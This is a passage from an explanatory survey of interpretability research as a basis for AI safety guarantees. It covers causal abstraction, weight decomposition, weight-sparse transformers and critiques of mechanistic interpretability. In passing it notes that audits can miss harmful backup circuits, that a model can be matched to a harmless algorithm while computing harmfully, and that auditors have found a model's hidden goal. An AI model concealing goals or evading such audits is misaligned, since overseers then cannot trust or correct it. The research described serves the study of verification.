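Gross also describes a project that would build proofs directly from the features of a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at all layers together. He notes that if these features were a complete explanation, one would expect them to interact only linearly, so that their effects could be worked out separately and then combined. But features that compose strictly into circuits can still interact nonlinearly. For example, if a car detector computes ReLU(wheel + window − 1), a wheel or a window alone gives 0, but both together give 1. The parts and their roles are fixed, yet adding their separate effects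 gives 0 instead of 1. A proof would have to bound such interactions even if the features composed strictly.

### How large the networks are and what was proved

The largest transformer in these explanation-based proofs performs modular addition and has a single layer, 128-dimensional vectors and about 200,000 weights, but the proved bound concerns only its MLP. The largest transformer with a proof about the accuracy of the whole model has about 8,000 weights and picks out the largest of several numbers.

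Average accuracy is also very different from a safety property. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Gross says that the same proof strategy can address claims that no bad input exists, but that the bounds might be much worse. The claim that a model never makes a mistake would probably be false for most of these models, because an accuracy of 99.92% means about 13,000 wrong answers.

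Some of the permutation proofs come closer to the kind of claim that safety requires, which must hold for every input. For at least one network, Wu and colleagues proved that the answer is right on all 14,400 inputs. However, running the network on every input took only 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the proof. The right answer also has an exact mathematical definition, and nobody has one for "never manipulates the user".

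Gross told Filan that his project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and became a way of judging explanations, because such proofs are so hard to get. He said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to extending them to larger models.

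## Looser relations between features and circuits

Many trained networks don't meet the conditions for strict composition, but the two safety plans might work with a looser relation between features and circuits. Researchers have tried matching a network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm, splitting up its weights instead of its activations, and training it with most of its connections missing. These approaches are relevant to the steps that depend on how parts make up wholes: finding the circuits that matter (E3), showing that no harmful feature takes part in them (E4), splitting the network (V1) and combining specifications (V4).

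### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Geiger and co-authors developed it for neural networks, building on work by Beckers and Halpern. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The map doesn't have to give each variable its own neuron. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

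Suppose the algorithm takes three numbers, computes S = x + y, and returns S + 2z. A network does the same task with two neurons:

a = x + y + z

b = x + y − z

output = 1.5a − 0.5b

Neither neuron equals S, but (a + b)/2 always does, and (a − b)/2 always equals z. We test the match by running the network on two inputs, then repeating the first run with S set to its value from the second.

| Run | S | z | a | b | Output |
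|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Second input (4, 3, 2) | 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| First input with S from the second | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The algorithm also returns 9 when S is 7 and z is 1. Copying only neuron a from the second run would give 12.5, because that neuron also carries part of z. The two neurons realise S jointly, and both help to realise z. Another network could use one neuron or a hundred for S and still match the algorithm.

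With a real model, nobody knows the map beforehand, so researchers usually train one. They score it by how often the network's answer after such a swap matches the one the algorithm predicts.

A correct map would repair V1, because it divides the activation space into separate parts even when the variables share neurons. It would also help with E3 by identifying a circuit's variables wherever they are stored. If the match held on every input, it would repair V4 too, since anything proved about the algorithm's output would then be true of the network's. E4 is harder because the map may leave part of the activation space unused, and a match on sampled inputs doesn't show what that part does on other inputs.

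### Maps that find any algorithm

The maps in most experiments are linear, like (a + b)/2 in the example, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, given a few further assumptions.

Two of these assumptions explain why. One is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The other is that, at every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that produces it, so the map can supply activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has room for the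 algorithm's steps in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of naming the person who receives something (IOI). Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. With non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when the models were untrained and had random weights.

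The 410-million-parameter model learned this task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. An untrained model can't do the task, so the early match must have come from the map. The score for linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The choice of map also affects claims about where a computation happens. A small network was trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps found the algorithm's variables in the early layers but much less reliably in the third, while non-linear maps found them equally well in all three.

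The safety plans therefore cannot use a match found with an unrestricted map as evidence, because an auditor could match a model to a harmless algorithm even if the model reached the same answers in a harmful way.

The usual reply is to restrict the maps. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but using them assumes the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found exceptions. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and recommend choosing case by case. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that these maps learned part of the task too.

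A better safeguard may be to test maps on new kinds of input. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The learned map failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model and distrust any result that the copy reproduces. These checks make a match more credible, but they cover only a sample of inputs, and V4 needs a match on every input.

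Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that what researchers can learn about a model depends on the interventions available to them. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, can look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations their experiments could not distinguish, as well as the one they prefer.

### Splitting up the weights

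Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for a network's parts in its weights, since these determine what it computes. They put all the weights into one long list θ and write it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a list as long as θ, so it can include weights from any neuron, attention head or layer. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible, and pushes the model to use few of them on any one input. A model might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single component to hold this fact, and removing that component to change nothing on inputs that don't use the fact.

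The two-neuron network above splits into two such components:

| | Added to neuron a | Added to neuron b | Output weights for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component for S | x + y | x + y | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Component for z | z | −z | 1 and −1 |
| Whole network | x + y + z | x + y − z | 1.5 and −0.5 |

When z is 0, deleting the second component from either layer or from both leaves the output at x + y. Each component spans both neurons and both layers but has one role.

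Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy models with known mechanisms: the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and a version of that network with the functions spread over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors, but it was hard to apply to larger models.

A later version of the method works on a small but complete language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up the weight matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, except those that turn tokens into vectors and back. To save memory, they used pieces that each belong to one matrix, read one direction and write another. These pieces can be grouped into components that span layers, but the researchers rarely did this. The model uses about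 10,000 pieces in total and needs an average of 205 at each token.

An extra network predicts which pieces the model needs at each token. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or in part, must leave the output nearly the same. Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination, so they test random ones and search for the most damaging ones. A 2025 predecessor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, used only random removals.

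A useless decomposition could pass an easier test that only requires the model to work with all the unneeded components removed. It could have a separate component for every training example, with whatever weights produce the right output. This would be a lookup table, unrelated to how the model works. It fails the stricter test because the unneeded components interfere as soon as some of them are switched back on.

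The stricter test could repair E3. Circuit tracing gives a separate circuit for each prompt. If the test holds, the pieces needed for two different prompts can be combined, and the combined set still gives the right output on both. Repeating this could in principle produce a circuit for a task and eventually an account of the whole model.

It only partly repairs E4. In the earlier max(a, b) example, it stops a researcher from ruling out both parts, because deleting both changes the output. But it still allows the researcher to count a as needed and b as not needed, so the circuit could leave out a harmful backup.

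How well the trained decomposition does on the test depends on how hard one searches for a damaging combination. The table shows the divergence between the original model's outputs and those of the model with unneeded pieces removed, where 0 means the outputs are identical.

| Steps of search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A long search finds ways of removing supposedly unneeded pieces that drastically change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable. Unused circuits contain some random noise, which a search can exploit to break even a decomposition that seems right. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but not for supporting a claim about all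 inputs.

The needed pieces also don't capture everything the model does. When the model runs on them alone, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training compute.

Some other results are more encouraging. When the number of available pieces increased eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the dictionaries of transcoders trained on the same model kept growing. The choice of pieces is therefore less arbitrary than with those dictionaries. Pieces can also span attention heads. Removing a single piece reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, whereas a researcher who used heads as parts would probably call one head in the model the previous-token head, because it mostly attends to the previous token.

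Even here, a piece may not have one fixed role. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming signal was positive and another when it was negative. They added a penalty to discourage this.

Of the steps, this approach repairs V1 most fully, since the pieces and a small remainder add up exactly to the matrices they came from. V4 remains open. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which pieces influence which, but they have only preliminary results on how pieces combine inside the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Without knowing how the pieces combine, nobody can derive what the whole does from what each piece does.

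*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies weight decomposition to larger models. A weight matrix can be split in many ways, so the paper narrows the choice by tying each piece to a feature in the activations. Its main comparison covers one matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To test whether a piece has a consistent meaning, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts that activate it and one that activates a different piece, and asked which was the odd one out. On Gemma, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as chance, for pieces found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

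However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. That requirement would let us combine circuits from different prompts. So the version that works on larger models lacks the property that made weight decomposition promising for E3.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Developers could train a network to have separate parts instead of looking for them in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

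They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting just the circuit from the intact network severely impaired performance on the task, so the rest of the network apparently couldn't do the task on its own.

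In one task, a model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in an early layer responds to both kinds of mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

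The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The table gives the number of connections between a circuit's main parts and the network.

| Task | Main parts | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a simple or nested list | 6 channels | 283 |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

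Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but think this would be difficult for the other two. This limits how far sparse training repairs E3, because an auditor looking for an unknown harmful circuit has no examples to start from and has to follow the connections.

The list circuit gives good evidence that the explanations are accurate. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The intact model and ordinary models of similar ability all made this mistake. This result is more convincing than an ablation on the original examples because it tests the explanation's prediction on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

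Sparse training brings a network closer to strict composition without reaching it. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where several nodes may share a concept and also have other functions. V1 and V4 still become easier, because checking a part with 41 connections requires far fewer assumptions about its surroundings than checking one with thousands. E4 also becomes easier for any circuit already found, because it has only a few nodes to check.

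The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It studied the same coding model and two models trained on simple stories, so it adds more detail than evidence about larger models.

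Sparse models might still help to explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to end the text with the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest building such sparse models for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal. A guarantee would also require a proven limit on how far the two models can differ, because the ordinary model could contain a circuit that the sparse one lacks.

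### Whether to keep looking for mechanisms

All of this work assumes that large networks contain parts that people could eventually describe. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is likely, and argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources.

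Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. They also argue that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short were accurate, they say, the model could probably be far smaller. Compressing the model that much would lose the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

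Their other argument is based on the field's record. They describe a DeepMind study that took months to find the components behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They also mention that DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They conclude that the returns from more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent".

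The point about unusual cases is serious for the enumerative plan, which fails if its descriptions have even rare exceptions. The argument from size is weaker against verification, because a computer can check a proof too long for anyone to read, although nobody has found such a proof for a large model. The verdict on the record seems too harsh. Auditors have used sparse autoencoders, among other methods, to find a model's hidden goal, and work on splitting up the weights of a complete language model came after the essay.

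Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They report using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to use dangerous knowledge. The approach doesn't require a list of features or circuits, but it also doesn't guarantee anything about untested inputs, and they don't claim that it does. They argue that people can make significant progress on safety without understanding mechanisms.

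Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has also stopped aiming for complete understanding, but it still studies the internals of models. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach and the ambitious search for complete explanations as separate orientations within the field. A pragmatic researcher chooses a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and keeps whatever method improves the result. An incomplete dictionary, a circuit with missing backups, or a method that doesn't involve features at all can be good enough for this.

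It is hard to know whether success on the chosen task will carry over to the real problem. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that detects a property accurately, even though steering the model along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour. They argue that the pragmatic approach needs explicit causal assumptions to show when a result should hold outside the test, though they don't reject the approach.
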